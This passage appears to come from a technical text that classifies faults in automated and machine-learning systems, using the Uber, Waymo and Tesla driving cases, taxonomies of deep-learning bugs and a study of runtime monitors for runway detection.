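A fault is deliberate if someone intended the action that turned out to be wrong, whether or not they foresaw the harm. Avižienis and colleagues write that deliberate, nonmalicious development faults usually come from trade-offs made to preserve performance, make a system easier to use or save money. Action suppression fits this description well, because Uber accepted slower emergency braking in exchange for fewer false alarms and relied on the operator to compensate for the delay.

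An operator can also commit a deliberate, nonmalicious fault, for example by breaking a rule without realising what damage may follow. The Tempe operator knew she was watching her phone, which Uber's rules forbade, but there is no evidence that she wanted to hurt anyone.

Under the capability viewpoint, a fault is either accidental or due to incompetence. The operator's fault counts as accidental because the NTSB ruled out any lack of driving experience or knowledge of the system. She had finished at least three weeks of training and had completed that route 73 times in autonomous mode. The label "accidental" fits poorly, though, because she was neglecting her job by streaming television at the wheel.

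A whole organisation can also be incompetent, and Uber's test programme is a plausible example. The Advanced Technologies Group had more than 1,000 staff but no safety division, no formal safety plan and no dedicated safety manager. The head of operations, who had no experience in safety management, also did that job. Cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. Even so, the company caught 18 operators breaking its phone rules in the eleven months to February 2018, so it had good reason to expect the behaviour that preceded the crash.

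In the autumn of 2017, Uber had also gone from two operators per car to one. A new tablet made it simpler to log events, and the change let the company run more cars. The NTSB objects that this trade-off, also deliberate, removed a layer of protection, as disabling Volvo's braking had done. Uber had a reason for each of these decisions, but together they left one person as the last defence, and nobody at the company had both the responsibility and the background to notice this.

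Avižienis and colleagues expect that a board of inquiry or a court will usually have to decide whether incompetence was involved. The NTSB is close to a board of inquiry, but its reports do not assign fault or blame. It found an "inadequate safety culture" at Uber. "Incompetence" is a stronger term, and applying it here is an interpretation. Uber's response gives that interpretation some support, because after the crash the company created a safety department and hired people with long experience to run it.

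### Learned components and the design around them

It is difficult to tell how much of this came from a neural network, because the NTSB mentions machine learning only in general terms and does not identify which parts of the software Uber had trained on data. Neural networks are typically used to sort sensor readings into vehicles, bicycles and pedestrians, so the unstable classifications may well have come from one. The goals, the treatment of tracking history and the braking limits look more like rules that engineers wrote.

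The NTSB gives two explanations of why the software never recognised the woman as a pedestrian, and they are hard to reconcile. In its description of the recorded data, it attributes the failure to her being away from a crosswalk, because the design made no allowance for jaywalkers. In its later analysis, it says that the software could identify pedestrians but that this one was too difficult to identify, and that the missing allowance affected only the path the software predicted. The misclassification was a consequence of the specification if the first explanation is right, and a limitation of the classifier, perhaps a learned one, if the second is.

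The second account is more likely because it agrees with the NTSB's explanation of path prediction. The software set no goal for pedestrians away from a crosswalk, but it could still predict from their speed that they would cross, as long as it kept classifying them as pedestrians. It must therefore have been able to classify someone away from a crosswalk as a pedestrian.

Either way, the wrong classes did not have to lead to a collision. Later processing can compensate for a wrong output, as in Burton's model, but here it made the problem worse. The sensors had detected the object more than five seconds before impact, and its successive positions would have shown it moving towards the car's lane, whatever it was. But the software ignored those earlier positions whenever the object's class changed, so it could not use them to predict the object's path.

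Uber later changed the software to keep the tracking history and to allow for jaywalkers. In a simulation of the crash, a version from September 2018 classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time. But Uber ran the simulation itself. The new version also differed from the old one in several ways, so the result does not show whether better classification or better use of the history would have prevented the crash on its own.

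### Whether everything becomes a development fault

The term "development fault" explains very little if it covers any decision that contributed to a crash. After a crash, it is always possible to name something the developers could have done differently. The 2004 definitions make this easy because they include omissions as faults and every modification as part of development. Avižienis and colleagues also acknowledge that people often recognise deliberate, nonmalicious faults only after a failure.

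One way to limit it is to ask what the developers could have known before the crash, and whether they had a workable alternative. By this test, failing to provide for jaywalkers was clearly a fault, since Uber prepared its operators for them. Disabling Volvo's braking was also a fault, because the two companies later solved both technical problems by moving Uber's radars to another frequency and setting priorities between the braking commands.

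Action suppression is harder to classify as a fault. NTSB accepts that delaying a manoeuvre may be reasonable in a system under development, and objects mainly to the lack of other protection. Uber reported no increase in false alarms after removing the suppression, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph, so this is weak evidence about false alarms at 45 mph. The strongest criticism is that the software could at least have alerted the operator when the one-second suppression began. NTSB reports no earlier sign that ignoring the tracking history was dangerous, so the case for calling that a fault depends more on hindsight.

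Under this test, the operator's inattention is still an operational fault. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road and the driving system as the probable cause of the crash and listed Uber's shortcomings as contributing factors. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to respond in time. People are poor at monitoring automation that seldom fails, and Uber did little to counter this, so the design was a vulnerability in addition to her fault. The two need different remedies, such as a phone ban for her inattention and, for the design, emergency braking that works even when an operator breaks the ban.

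### Waymo and the school buses

A similar question arose in 2025 over Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. Texas law requires drivers to stop and stay stopped for a school bus showing its stop signals, but Waymo cars in Austin repeatedly drove past such buses. Good Morning America reported that by the time Waymo announced a recall, the school district had counted at least 19 cases since August, with no reported injuries. Media reports had already prompted the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American vehicle-safety regulator, to open an investigation on 17 October, according to its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025).

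Waymo gave its explanation in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it submitted on 10 December. Its cars had a feature that kept them from holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. A software version dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. With the new version, a car stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on to clear the road. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions related to this behaviour.

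The feature had caused no such trouble before the update, and the new prediction method might have been harmless without the feature. Either could be the fault, and either would be an internal software fault from development. Waymo left the form's field for the cause blank, but it seems to have treated the priority rule as the fault. The only change it describes is that the corrected software no longer puts getting out of the way above staying stopped for a school bus. In the recall report, Waymo doesn't say whether it also changed the prediction method, and mentions only unspecified other improvements around school buses. The priority rule was a deliberate design decision with unintended consequences. Waymo doesn't say in the report whether the prediction method was a neural network, but a written rule again turned a mistaken prediction into a dangerous movement.

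The recall covered 3,067 driving systems, and Waymo had updated all of them by 17 November, but the violations continued. Government Technology quotes a complaint from Austin that the company's software updates were "clearly not working as intended", and NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) lists further incidents on 12 and 14 January 2026.

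On 12 January the car stopped for the bus. It then sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to a remote assistant, a person in Michigan who advises Waymo's cars. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

This account does not involve the priority rule, so the incident does not show that the repair failed. The assistant's answer was an operational, external, human-made fault, like the Uber operator's inattention. It had an effect because the software let one wrong answer end the stop, a vulnerability that does not appear in the recall report. The NTSB had not published a probable cause by September 2026, and its account remains preliminary.

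## A software fault that disrupted Tesla's vision networks in 2021

In the autumn of 2021, Tesla recalled nearly 12,000 cars that had a test version of its driver-assistance software, Full Self-Driving (Beta), because some of them gave collision warnings or braked for no reason. Waymo did not say whether a neural network made the predictions behind its school-bus violations, but Tesla did mention neural networks when it explained the recall. The fault it described was in the software that ran them.

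### From the update to the false braking

The account below comes from Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2021), which the company filed with NHTSA and amended on 22 December. Late on Saturday 23 October, Tesla sent the cars a new software release, 2021.36.5.2, over the air. The trouble then developed in four steps:

1. The release introduced a fault in the communication between two of the car's onboard chips. It took effect when a car woke from Sentry Mode or Summon Standby Mode, in which one of the chips sleeps to save power.
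2. Because of the lost communication, the video neural networks on that chip could run less consistently than they should.
3. With other vehicles nearby, the inconsistency could produce negative velocities for them.
4. The car could then give a false forward-collision warning, apply its automatic emergency brakes, or both.

Tesla does not explain how inconsistent running leads to a negative velocity. One possibility is a timing problem, since a system that estimates velocity from video has to compare positions at successive moments. Suppose the car ahead is pulling away, and the gap grows from 30 to 30.5 metres in a tenth of a second. If the software receives these two correct measurements in the wrong order, it will calculate that the gap is shrinking at 5 metres per second.

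When a car brakes for no reason, the driver behind may run into it. Uber delayed hard braking in its test cars with this danger in mind. Tesla received 39 customer reports that were or might have been related to the fault, and knew of no crashes or injuries.

The first reports came in on Sunday morning. Within hours, Tesla cancelled the release for cars that had not yet installed it. On cars that had, it switched off the collision warnings and emergency braking, restored earlier software, or did both. By evening its engineers could reliably reproduce the problem, and they had identified the cause and written a corrected release, 2021.36.5.3. They tested it overnight, began sending it out on Monday morning, and switched the warnings and braking back on in cars that had installed it.

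On Tuesday Tesla decided to issue a recall, although the repair was already under way. NHTSA had recently asked the company why it had not issued a recall when it updated its Autopilot software to detect emergency vehicles better, which may explain the decision (Claims Journal, *Tesla Recalls Nearly 12,000 U.S. Vehicles Over Software Communication Error*, 2021).

In its original filing of 29 October, Tesla counted 11,704 cars and reported that all but 17 had already been repaired. Its amended report raises the number to 11,728 and states that every car had the corrected release or a later one by 12 November. The repair required no new parts. Tesla's *Update Vehicle Firmware to Correct False FCWs or AEBs* (2021), a bulletin for its service centres, tells mechanics to check the version number on the touchscreen and update the software if necessary, and allows three minutes for the job.

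### Whether the weights were at fault

On the five viewpoints, Tesla's fault is classified as development, internal, human-made, software and nonmalicious. The weakness in the Airbus software L104, which was also an update, has the same classification. Unlike that weakness, Tesla's fault needed no external fault to do harm. It was dormant until the car woke from standby, which cars do routinely.

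Tesla does not mention the networks' weights in the recall report, so it is an inference that they were unchanged and did not contribute to the problem. The best evidence is that the problem depended on waking from a sleep mode. Wrong weights would produce the same wrong output from the same video whether or not a chip had been asleep. The correction also supports this inference, since the only change Tesla describes in 2021.36.5.3 is a repair to the communication between the chips.

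The speed of the repair is weaker evidence. Retraining and testing a large vision network would probably take longer than a day, but Tesla could have restored an older set of weights in that time. Release 2021.36.5.2 may also have contained newly trained weights, but nothing in Tesla's account suggests that the corrected release replaced them.

An analyst who draws the system boundary around the vision networks alone would call the fault external, because it was in the software and the chip-to-chip link that the networks depended on. That classification would be useful to the team that trains the networks, since more training data would not have helped.

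### What counts as software in a neural network

The 2004 taxonomy counts data as software, so the software category covers many parts of a system with a neural network. It includes the code that runs the finished network, where Tesla's fault was, and the framework, a general-purpose library such as TensorFlow or PyTorch that does the arithmetic. It also includes the developers' own training code, which defines the layers and starts the training, as well as the training data and the learned weights. Hyperparameters also belong to the category. These are settings the developers choose, such as the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights.

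Jahan, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Detection and Diagnosis of Faults in Deep Neural Networks*, give an example from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. A network written to sort pictures of car crashes into minor, moderate and severe was right about 32 per cent of the time, roughly what guessing would achieve. The accepted answer identified three faults. The last layer did not have exactly three outputs, one for each class. The function applied to those outputs and the loss function, which measures the error that training is meant to reduce, were both poor choices for more than two classes. All three faults were in the programmer's code, but some of the damage was in the weights, because training had adjusted them towards the wrong goal.

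Whether learned weights count as software depends partly on the definition. They are stored numbers, so under the 2004 definition they are data, and a fault in them is a software fault. They also resemble a compiled program. If the machine instructions that a compiler produces from source code are wrong, engineers usually correct the source and compile it again. Similarly, developers seldom edit weights by hand, but instead change the data, code or hyperparameters and train again.

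The comparison does not hold when someone tries to trace a fault. An engineer can often trace a wrong machine instruction to a line of source code. Training involves chance, so the same code and data can produce different weights on a second run, and Jahan, Shah and colleagues point out that an individual value among millions may mean little on its own. So although it is correct to call bad weights a software fault, the label does little to help a developer find the cause. It is more useful to say that the training process failed and left a dormant fault in the network, as the programmer's slip did in the infusion pump. The developer can then look for the earlier fault that made the training fail.

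Even that earlier fault may not be unique. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2025), in *Fault Localisation and Repair for DL Systems*, tested tools that diagnose badly performing networks. When they accepted only the known repair as correct, the best existing tool found 31 per cent of the faults on average. They then searched for other repairs that worked as well or better, and counting those as well raised the best figure to 61 per cent. For instance, a network that has learned too little might improve with a higher learning rate or longer training, so either setting could be called the fault. The 2004 definition of a fault as an "adjudged" cause fits this well.

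### The faults that developers report

Researchers have tried to find out which of these parts go wrong in practice by reading what developers write about their problems. The best-known study is *Taxonomy of Real Faults in Deep Learning Systems* (Humbatova, Jahangirova and colleagues, 2019). The researchers examined 1,059 artefacts about projects that used TensorFlow, Keras or PyTorch. Of these, 477 were discussions on Stack Overflow and 582 were problem reports and code changes on GitHub, a site where programmers share and maintain code. At least two researchers labelled each artefact with the cause of the problem, and they settled disagreements in meetings. Only 149 artefacts described a fault specific to deep learning.

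They then interviewed 20 researchers and practitioners, starting with a general question about the problems and bugs they had faced. The interviews added 226 instances, for a total of 375, which the researchers grouped into 92 types under five main branches:

| Branch | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The network's type, layers and structure | Too many layers for the task |
| Tensors and inputs | The shape, type or format of the arrays of numbers that pass through the network | A picture's colour channels in the wrong position |
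| Training | Data, preprocessing, hyperparameters, loss function and testing | Wrong labels in the training data |
| GPU usage | The graphics processors that do the arithmetic | A faulty transfer of data to the processor |
| API | Calls to the framework's functions | A missing call |

Training is the largest branch, mostly because of the interviews. Interviewees brought up a shortage of training data 14 times, but none of the 149 relevant artefacts concerned it. Arrays of the wrong shape came up 21 times in the artefacts and only five times in the interviews. This makes sense because people online can correct someone's code but can't supply thousands of extra training images. A study based only on online reports would therefore have made neural network faults look much more like ordinary coding mistakes.

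To check the result, Humbatova and colleagues surveyed 21 other developers about 15 categories of fault. At least half of the respondents had met 13 of the 15. The exceptions were a missing, redundant or wrong layer (24 per cent) and a poorly chosen activation function, the simple function applied within a layer (43 per cent). Problems with training data were the most widely reported, at 95 per cent, and 78 per cent of those who had met them said they took a lot of effort to fix. The survey is small, and 13 of the respondents were personal contacts of the researchers, so it confirms that the categories are familiar but is weak evidence of how often each fault occurs.

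Humbatova and colleagues' taxonomy also deliberately excludes bugs in the frameworks themselves and general programming mistakes that could occur in any software. In an early random sample of 100 problem reports and code changes from GitHub, 97 were about something other than using the framework, typically general mistakes. These rules would probably have excluded Tesla's communication fault, even though it disrupted neural networks and made cars brake. A safety engineer who used the taxonomy as a checklist would need a second list for faults in everything around the network.

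None of the 92 types is a change to the weights after training. This fits the view that weights usually go wrong because of something earlier in development, but the study was very unlikely to find such changes, because developers who ask for help with building a network are unlikely to notice that a particle has changed one weight in a million.

Other researchers have since covered some of what the taxonomy left out. *A Comprehensive Study of Bugs in Modern Distributed Deep Learning Systems* (2025) identifies 28 root causes of bugs in frameworks that split training and inference across many machines. The original categories also remain in use. *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (2025) uses them to sort real faults, then examines how closely artificial faults resemble those real ones.

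### Faults in attention-based networks

Most of the networks that developers discussed in 2019 were older types than the transformers behind today's language models. Transformers rely on attention, which calculates how much each part of the input should influence the processing of every other part. In *Taxonomy of Faults in Attention-Based Neural Networks*, Jahan, Rajput and colleagues (2025) collected 555 faults from 96 projects, reported between 2021 and 2024. Of these, 27.6 per cent fitted the taxonomy of Humbatova and colleagues and 20.4 per cent were general programming faults. The remaining 52 per cent fitted no existing taxonomy, so the researchers created seven new categories for them.

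Faults involving masks are the largest new category, making up a quarter of the attention-specific faults. A mask stops a network from using certain parts of its input. For example, when a language model learns to predict the next word of a sentence, the mask has to hide that word, or the model can copy it.

The figure of 52 per cent needs some care because Jahan, Rajput and colleagues searched for reports with words such as "attention" and "transformer", so they were bound to find many faults in attention. The study is therefore better evidence of how attention fails than of how often it fails. They also checked 384 faults from older types of network and found none that belonged in the new categories, which is unsurprising because a network without attention has no attention mask to get wrong.

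In some of these faults, as in Tesla's, the code that runs a network corrupts its output without changing its weights. In one, the language model BERT saved intermediate results for words it had already processed, to avoid recalculating them. When new words arrived, the code failed to update their positions relative to the earlier ones. The model then calculated the wrong attention between words and produced corrupted output without any error message.

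Such silent symptoms accounted for 21.9 per cent of the attention-specific faults, and a further 14.2 per cent had latent symptoms, which appear only after long operation or in rare conditions. Drivers noticed Tesla's fault overnight because their cars braked, but a language model may write slightly worse sentences for months without anyone noticing.

To find silent faults, Jahan, Rajput and colleagues (2026) built a diagnostic tool, which they describe in *Hierarchical Fault Detection and Diagnosis for Transformer Architectures*. The tool measures how each component of a transformer behaves during training and uses the measurements to identify the faulty component and the likely cause. The researchers trained and tested it on 5,556 labelled runs, produced by injecting faults into seven models. It distinguished faulty runs from correct ones with F1 scores between 0.826 and 0.909. F1 combines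 the share of faults found with the share of alarms that are right, and a perfect score is 1. In a trial with 21 developers, the share of correct repairs rose from 57.1 per cent without the tool to 83.3 per cent with it. Injected faults are easier to label than real ones and may be easier to diagnose, although the researchers also tried the tool on real faults from public projects.

One of their real examples shows why looking at the weights can mislead. A function in Diffusers, a library for image-generating models, saves time by copying three sets of weights into one combined set. The model then uses only the combined set, but the three originals remain in memory. If a developer later trains the model further with a common method that attaches small adjustments to the originals, training finishes without an error, but the model behaves as before. The newly trained values may be good, but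 the running code never uses them.

*When Agents Fail* (2026) extends this kind of research to AI agents by studying bugs in those built on language models.

### Why most software faults are development faults

Because a program does not wear out, somebody must have introduced any wrong instruction it contains, either before release or in a later update. The 2004 taxonomy counts both as development. Errors in hyperparameters, training data and trained weights also enter during development. Nearly everything that engineers would call a bug is therefore both a software fault and a development fault.

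The list of 31 classes seems to contradict this, because only five of its 13 classes of software fault arise during development. The other eight arise during use and cover things that people do to a working system, such as entering a wrong setting or introducing a virus. They count as software faults because they affect programs or data, though the program itself may be exactly as its developers left it.

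Configuration mistakes are the less clear-cut of these exceptions. Jahan, Rajput and colleagues describe a default setting in DeBERTa, a language model derived from BERT, that turned off the special attention mechanism the model was designed to use. The model gave no warning and behaved like BERT. Since the default came with the software, it was a development fault. If an operator had switched off the same feature by mistake in a running service, the effect would have been the same, but the fault would have been operational and external.

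*A Survey on Failure Analysis and Fault Injection in AI Systems* classes some of these cases separately as deployment faults, which include wrong file paths, outdated models and badly allocated computing resources. The 2004 taxonomy has no deployment phase; development lasts until the system has passed its acceptance tests and is ready for service, and then use begins. A wrong file path could therefore be a development fault if an engineer enters it the day before acceptance and an operational fault if an administrator enters it the day after.

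Maintenance makes this even harder, because a strict reader could count any change of settings during use as maintenance, and therefore as development. For configuration, the distinction between development and operational faults would then largely disappear. A workable rule is to count changes to the program or the weights as development, and the use of settings the program already offered as operation.

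An outdated model fits neither description well, because the world has changed but nobody has changed the model. The closest match in the taxonomy is an omission by whoever should have retrained it. Since retraining is maintenance, that would again be a development fault.

The classification of malicious software depends on when it enters the system. Avižienis and colleagues list malicious software among the intruders in a system's use environment, alongside hackers and corrupt insiders, so a virus that reaches a car's computer on the road is an operational, external fault. Logic bombs and poisoned training data enter during development, so they are development faults.

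Even these exceptions often also involve a development fault in the form of a vulnerability. For example, an administrator's wrong file path does more damage if the program loads an old model without warning than if it fails to start.

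## External faults in driver assistance and runway detection

In 2021, a fault in Tesla's own software caused false braking in cars using Full Self-Driving. On 17 October 2024, NHTSA began investigating Full Self-Driving after crashes in which the fault seems to have been external, namely sun glare, fog or airborne dust.

### Tesla crashes in glare, fog and dust

Tesla's Full Self-Driving steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver must supervise it and take over when necessary. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) describes four crashes in which a Tesla using the software entered an area of reduced visibility. One crash killed a pedestrian, and another reportedly injured someone. The investigation covered an estimated 2,410,002 vehicles.

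Tesla's software relies on cameras alone. The company began to phase out radar in mid-2021 and introduced what NHTSA calls a degradation detection system, software meant to detect when camera visibility is too poor and warn the driver.

By March 2026 NHTSA had counted nine crashes, still with one death and one injury. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that in the crashes the agency had reviewed, the software did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or did not alert the driver until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers to the agency revealed more crashes in similar conditions, and in each the software had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

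On 18 March 2026 the agency therefore upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage that can lead to a recall. In the document that opened this stage, which has the same title, NHTSA raised the estimate to 3,203,754 vehicles and listed six more recent incidents to examine.

The description of the alleged defect also changed. In 2024 it was a failure to react appropriately to reduced visibility, but by 2026 it was a failure to detect that poor visibility had degraded the system and to warn the driver. Under the later description, a camera that cannot see through thick fog is not itself the defect, provided the car detects the problem in time and hands over to the driver.

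Tesla reported the fatal crash of 28 November 2023 to NHTSA on 27 June 2024, and the next day it began to develop an update to the degradation detection system. Tesla concluded from its own analysis that the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. In April 2025 it announced a "direct photon-counting" capability that it said eliminates the effect of glare on the cameras. In March 2026 NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released the detection update or which cars had it.

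The nine crashes are little help in estimating how often the software fails in poor visibility. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying such crashes uniformly, and the agency believes this may have led to under-reporting. On the other hand, nine is a small number for a fleet of this size. A fair comparison would need the distance driven in fog and glare, with and without the software.

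In July 2026 NHTSA sent Tesla 24 further questions in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). The agency asked which visibility conditions the software cannot recognise, and why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. It also asked about an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us". The title is weak evidence that someone at Tesla saw a use for radar.

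The answers were due on 12 August, though NHTSA (2026) gave Tesla until 23 September to answer a question about reducing false alarms. Little of the company's side is public. Soon after the March upgrade, Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* counted 55 documents on the investigation's web page, nearly all of which were fully redacted or requests for redaction. The investigation was still open in October 2026, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026), and NHTSA's claim of a defect remains an allegation.

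### Classifying the weather and the missed warning

Fog is clearly operational, external, natural and nonmalicious. The fifth viewpoint, dimension, is harder to classify because the 2004 taxonomy treats every natural fault as a hardware fault. Glare that overwhelms a camera's sensor and dust on a lens can reasonably be classified this way. But fog between the camera and the car ahead affects only the data that the network receives, not the hardware, and none of the taxonomy's 31 classes covers a natural fault that affects data.

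Whether fog should count as a fault at all is also debatable, because a car's designers should expect it, just as they should expect jaywalking on a city street. NHTSA describes glare, fog and airborne dust as relatively common. It limits its definition of reduced visibility to conditions that the car cannot clear, which excludes ordinary rain and darkness because cars have wipers and headlights.

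If NHTSA is right, the failure to detect degraded visibility is a vulnerability. It would be classified as development, internal, human-made, software and nonmalicious, the same as the weakness in the Airbus software L104. The automotive standards call this kind of performance limit a functional insufficiency.

Another possible fault is the removal of the radar, which was a deliberate design decision about hardware. A quieter alert may also have made drivers slower to respond, and the drivers may not have been watching the road. NHTSA writes that they may have been unaware that the conditions exceeded what the software could handle, or that they were responsible for intervening. Tesla states in small print on its website that drivers must supervise the system, but Elon Musk, the company's chief executive, wrote on X that it "can operate in all conditions", in reply to a user who had posted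 that it struggled in fog, rain and direct sunlight. The inattention of a driver who believed him would be an operational, external fault, but Tesla would have contributed to it.

### Three kinds of dangerous input

Tesla's degradation detection system is a runtime monitor, which checks another component while it runs and intervenes when it detects a problem. The infusion pump's check on its stored rate is a very simple runtime monitor. A neural network is harder to monitor because there is often no other way to get the right answer and check the network's output against it. For example, a network that detects pedestrians would be unnecessary if another kind of program could locate them reliably.

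Researchers have therefore developed monitors that look for signs of danger instead of checking the answer itself. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, sort these monitors by the kind of input they are meant to catch. They call a potentially dangerous input a data threat and use three sets of inputs to define it. O contains the inputs that comply with the ODD, and D contains those that come from the same distribution as the training data. S, the model scope, contains the inputs that this particular network gets right. An input i can then be a threat in three ways:

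- An ODD violation lies outside the conditions for which the developers designed the system: i ∉ O.
- An out-of-distribution threat lies inside the ODD but outside the training distribution: i ∈ O and i ∉ D.
- An in-distribution error lies inside both, but the network gets it wrong anyway: i ∈ D and i ∉ S.

A network that finds the runway in pictures from a landing aircraft might have an ODD limited to clear daylight. A picture taken at night would then be an ODD violation. A daylight picture of a desert runway may be an out-of-distribution threat if every runway in the training data had grass around it. If the network draws its box around a taxiway in a picture much like its training pictures, that is an in-distribution error. An attacker can also cause such an error by altering the picture.

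The word "threat" covers both unfamiliar inputs and in-distribution errors. An unfamiliar input, such as a picture of the desert runway, is only potentially dangerous, because networks often handle such inputs correctly. An in-distribution error is a failure by definition, so confirming one requires knowing the right answer.

Dario and colleagues also distinguish two ways an input can differ from the training data. In a covariate shift, the scene has the same sort of content but looks different, for example because of the light or the sensor. In a semantic shift, the scene contains something new, such as a type of object that never appeared in training. Covariate shifts are easier to detect, since a monitor can measure an image's brightness without identifying what is in it.

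The definitions assume that D lies entirely within O, meaning that developers train a network only on data from its intended operating conditions. This need not be true, and it was not true in the paper's own experiment until more than a third of the data were removed.

### The runway experiment

The experiment tests monitors for vision-based landing, in which a computer works out an aircraft's position from where the runway appears in a camera picture. The network draws a box around the runway. Its ODD has four conditions: the runway has distinctive markings, it is fully visible, it is the only one the aircraft is in a position to land on, and the picture shows clear daylight without fog, rain or other bad weather.

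To be in a position to land, the aircraft has to be inside a cone-shaped region in front of the runway, 0.08 to 3 nautical miles away. It has to descend at an angle between 2.2 and 3.8 degrees and roll no more than 10 degrees to either side. Its sideways position, pitch and yaw have similar limits.

The training set contained 12,212 synthetic pictures made with Google Earth Studio. Dario and colleagues kept the 7,868 pictures (about 64 per cent) that lay inside the cone and discarded the rest. They used 6,410 pictures of 22 runways to train the network and 1,458 pictures of five other runways to validate it. The network was YOLOv5-n, the smallest model in a widely used family of object detectors. It had already been trained to detect everyday objects, and they trained it further on the runways.

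They tested it on 2,212 synthetic pictures of 79 new runways. Then they made copies of the whole test set with five corruptions (brightness, defocus blur, frosted blur, fog and random noise) at three severities each. This gave 15 corrupted sets, or 33,180 pictures.

Each picture passed through three monitors in series:

1. The ODD monitor checked whether the aircraft's recorded position and attitude were within the cone. It did not look at the picture.
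2. The distribution monitor measured four properties of the picture: brightness, saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied the pixels are) and the amount of edges. It rejected the picture if any of the four was extreme by the standards of the training set.
3. The model-scope monitor ran after the detector. It compared values from the detector's last layer with those that had accompanied correct detections in training, and rejected detections whose values fell outside the usual ranges.

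Dario and colleagues scored each box by dividing the area it shared with the correct box by the total area the two boxes covered. A perfect match scores 1, and they required at least 0.7, which is stricter than the more common 0.5. A box of the right size that is too far to the left by a fifth of its width scores only 0.67 and counts as wrong. A picture counted as misread if the detector missed the runway or drew any wrong box.

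They then used three measures for each monitor, all of them fractions of the total number of pictures, n:

- safety gain = (misread pictures that the monitor rejects) / n
- residual hazard = (misread pictures that the monitor accepts) / n
- availability cost = (correctly read pictures that the monitor rejects) / n

Suppose a detector misreads 20 pictures out of 100, and a monitor rejects 8 of those and 15 that the detector read correctly. The safety gain is 0.08, the residual hazard is 0.12 and the availability cost is 0.15. Safety gain and residual hazard always add up to the detector's error rate, here 0.20, because the monitor either rejects or accepts each misread picture.

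### Results on clean pictures

Without a monitor, the detector misread 20.2 per cent of the uncorrupted test pictures. The last two columns of the table, calculated from the published figures, give the detector's error rate on the pictures that each monitor rejected and on those it accepted.

| Monitor | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Misread among rejected | Misread among accepted |
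|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.202 | 0 | – | 20% |
| ODD | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 22% | 20% |
| Distribution | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 21% | 20% |
| Model-scope | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 38% | 18% |
| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 24% | 18% |

Dario and colleagues emphasise that the monitors complement each other. Together they caught nearly half of the misread pictures, more than twice as many as any single monitor caught. But they also rejected pictures that the detector had read correctly, and these made up 31 per cent of all the pictures. The researchers conclude that such a system would not be available often enough for safety-critical use.

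The results in the last two columns are even less encouraging. A useful monitor should reject pictures that the detector is more likely to misread, and only the model-scope monitor did this to any great extent. The detector made almost as many mistakes on the pictures that the ODD and distribution monitors accepted as on the ones they rejected, so rejecting pictures at random would have worked nearly as well.

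The ODD monitor is meant to refuse pictures from outside the cone, where the designers have promised nothing about the detector, rather than to predict mistakes. Refusing such a picture is therefore right even if the detector would have read it correctly, although the refusal still counts as a loss in the availability cost. The figures show that, at least for these pictures, the limits of the ODD did not match the limits of the detector's ability.

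Adding a monitor can also reduce availability more than it improves safety. The ODD monitor had a safety gain of 0.074 when combined with either of the other two, but the availability cost was 0.203 with the model-scope monitor and 0.275 with the distribution monitor.

### Results on corrupted pictures

The distribution monitor did much better on the corrupted pictures, which it was designed for. The first three columns of figures below give the percentage of pictures the detector misread, and the last three give the percentage the distribution monitor rejected, whether or not the detector had read them correctly. On clean pictures, the detector misread 20.2% and the monitor rejected 19.1%.

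| Corruption | Misread, mild | Misread, medium | Misread, severe | Rejected, mild | Rejected, medium | Rejected, severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 28.1 | 45.1 | 60.5 | 81.0 | 98.3 | 100 |
| Defocus blur | 24.6 | 42.1 | 61.6 | 34.0 | 100 | 100 |
| Fog | 24.2 | 26.1 | 29.3 | 40.0 | 78.6 | 94.7 |
| Frosted blur | 27.2 | 38.6 | 40.7 | 19.6 | 19.4 | 71.7 |
| Noise | 31.9 | 60.0 | 81.6 | 99.8 | 100 | 100 |

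For severe brightness, defocus blur and noise, the monitor left no residual hazard because it rejected every picture, including those the detector had read correctly. In severe fog, the detector still read about 71 per cent of the pictures correctly, but the monitor rejected nearly all of them. Dario and colleagues consider this acceptable because such corruptions are rare in practice. Random noise may be rare on a working camera, but fog is less rare at many airports.

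Frosted blur, which looks like a view through frosted glass, was the most worrying corruption. At medium severity it almost doubled the detector's error rate, from 20.2 to 38.6 per cent, but the distribution monitor rejected 19.4 per cent of the pictures, almost the same share as without corruption. The blur presumably left the four measured properties within their usual ranges. This resembles the failure that NHTSA alleges in Tesla's software, in which visibility worsens and the monitor doesn't detect it.

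The model-scope monitor was a weak substitute. In severe noise the detector misread 81.6 per cent of the pictures, but the monitor caught misreadings in only 4.7 per cent of all the pictures. Dario and colleagues explain that the monitor depends on the detector's internal values, so a disturbance that affects the detector can affect the monitor too. Another likely reason is that the monitor examines the detector's boxes, and there may be none when the detector misses the runway altogether. The model-scope monitor helped more where the distribution monitor had failed. In medium frosted blur, adding it raised the safety gain from 0.060 to 0.112, but most of the misread pictures still went undetected.

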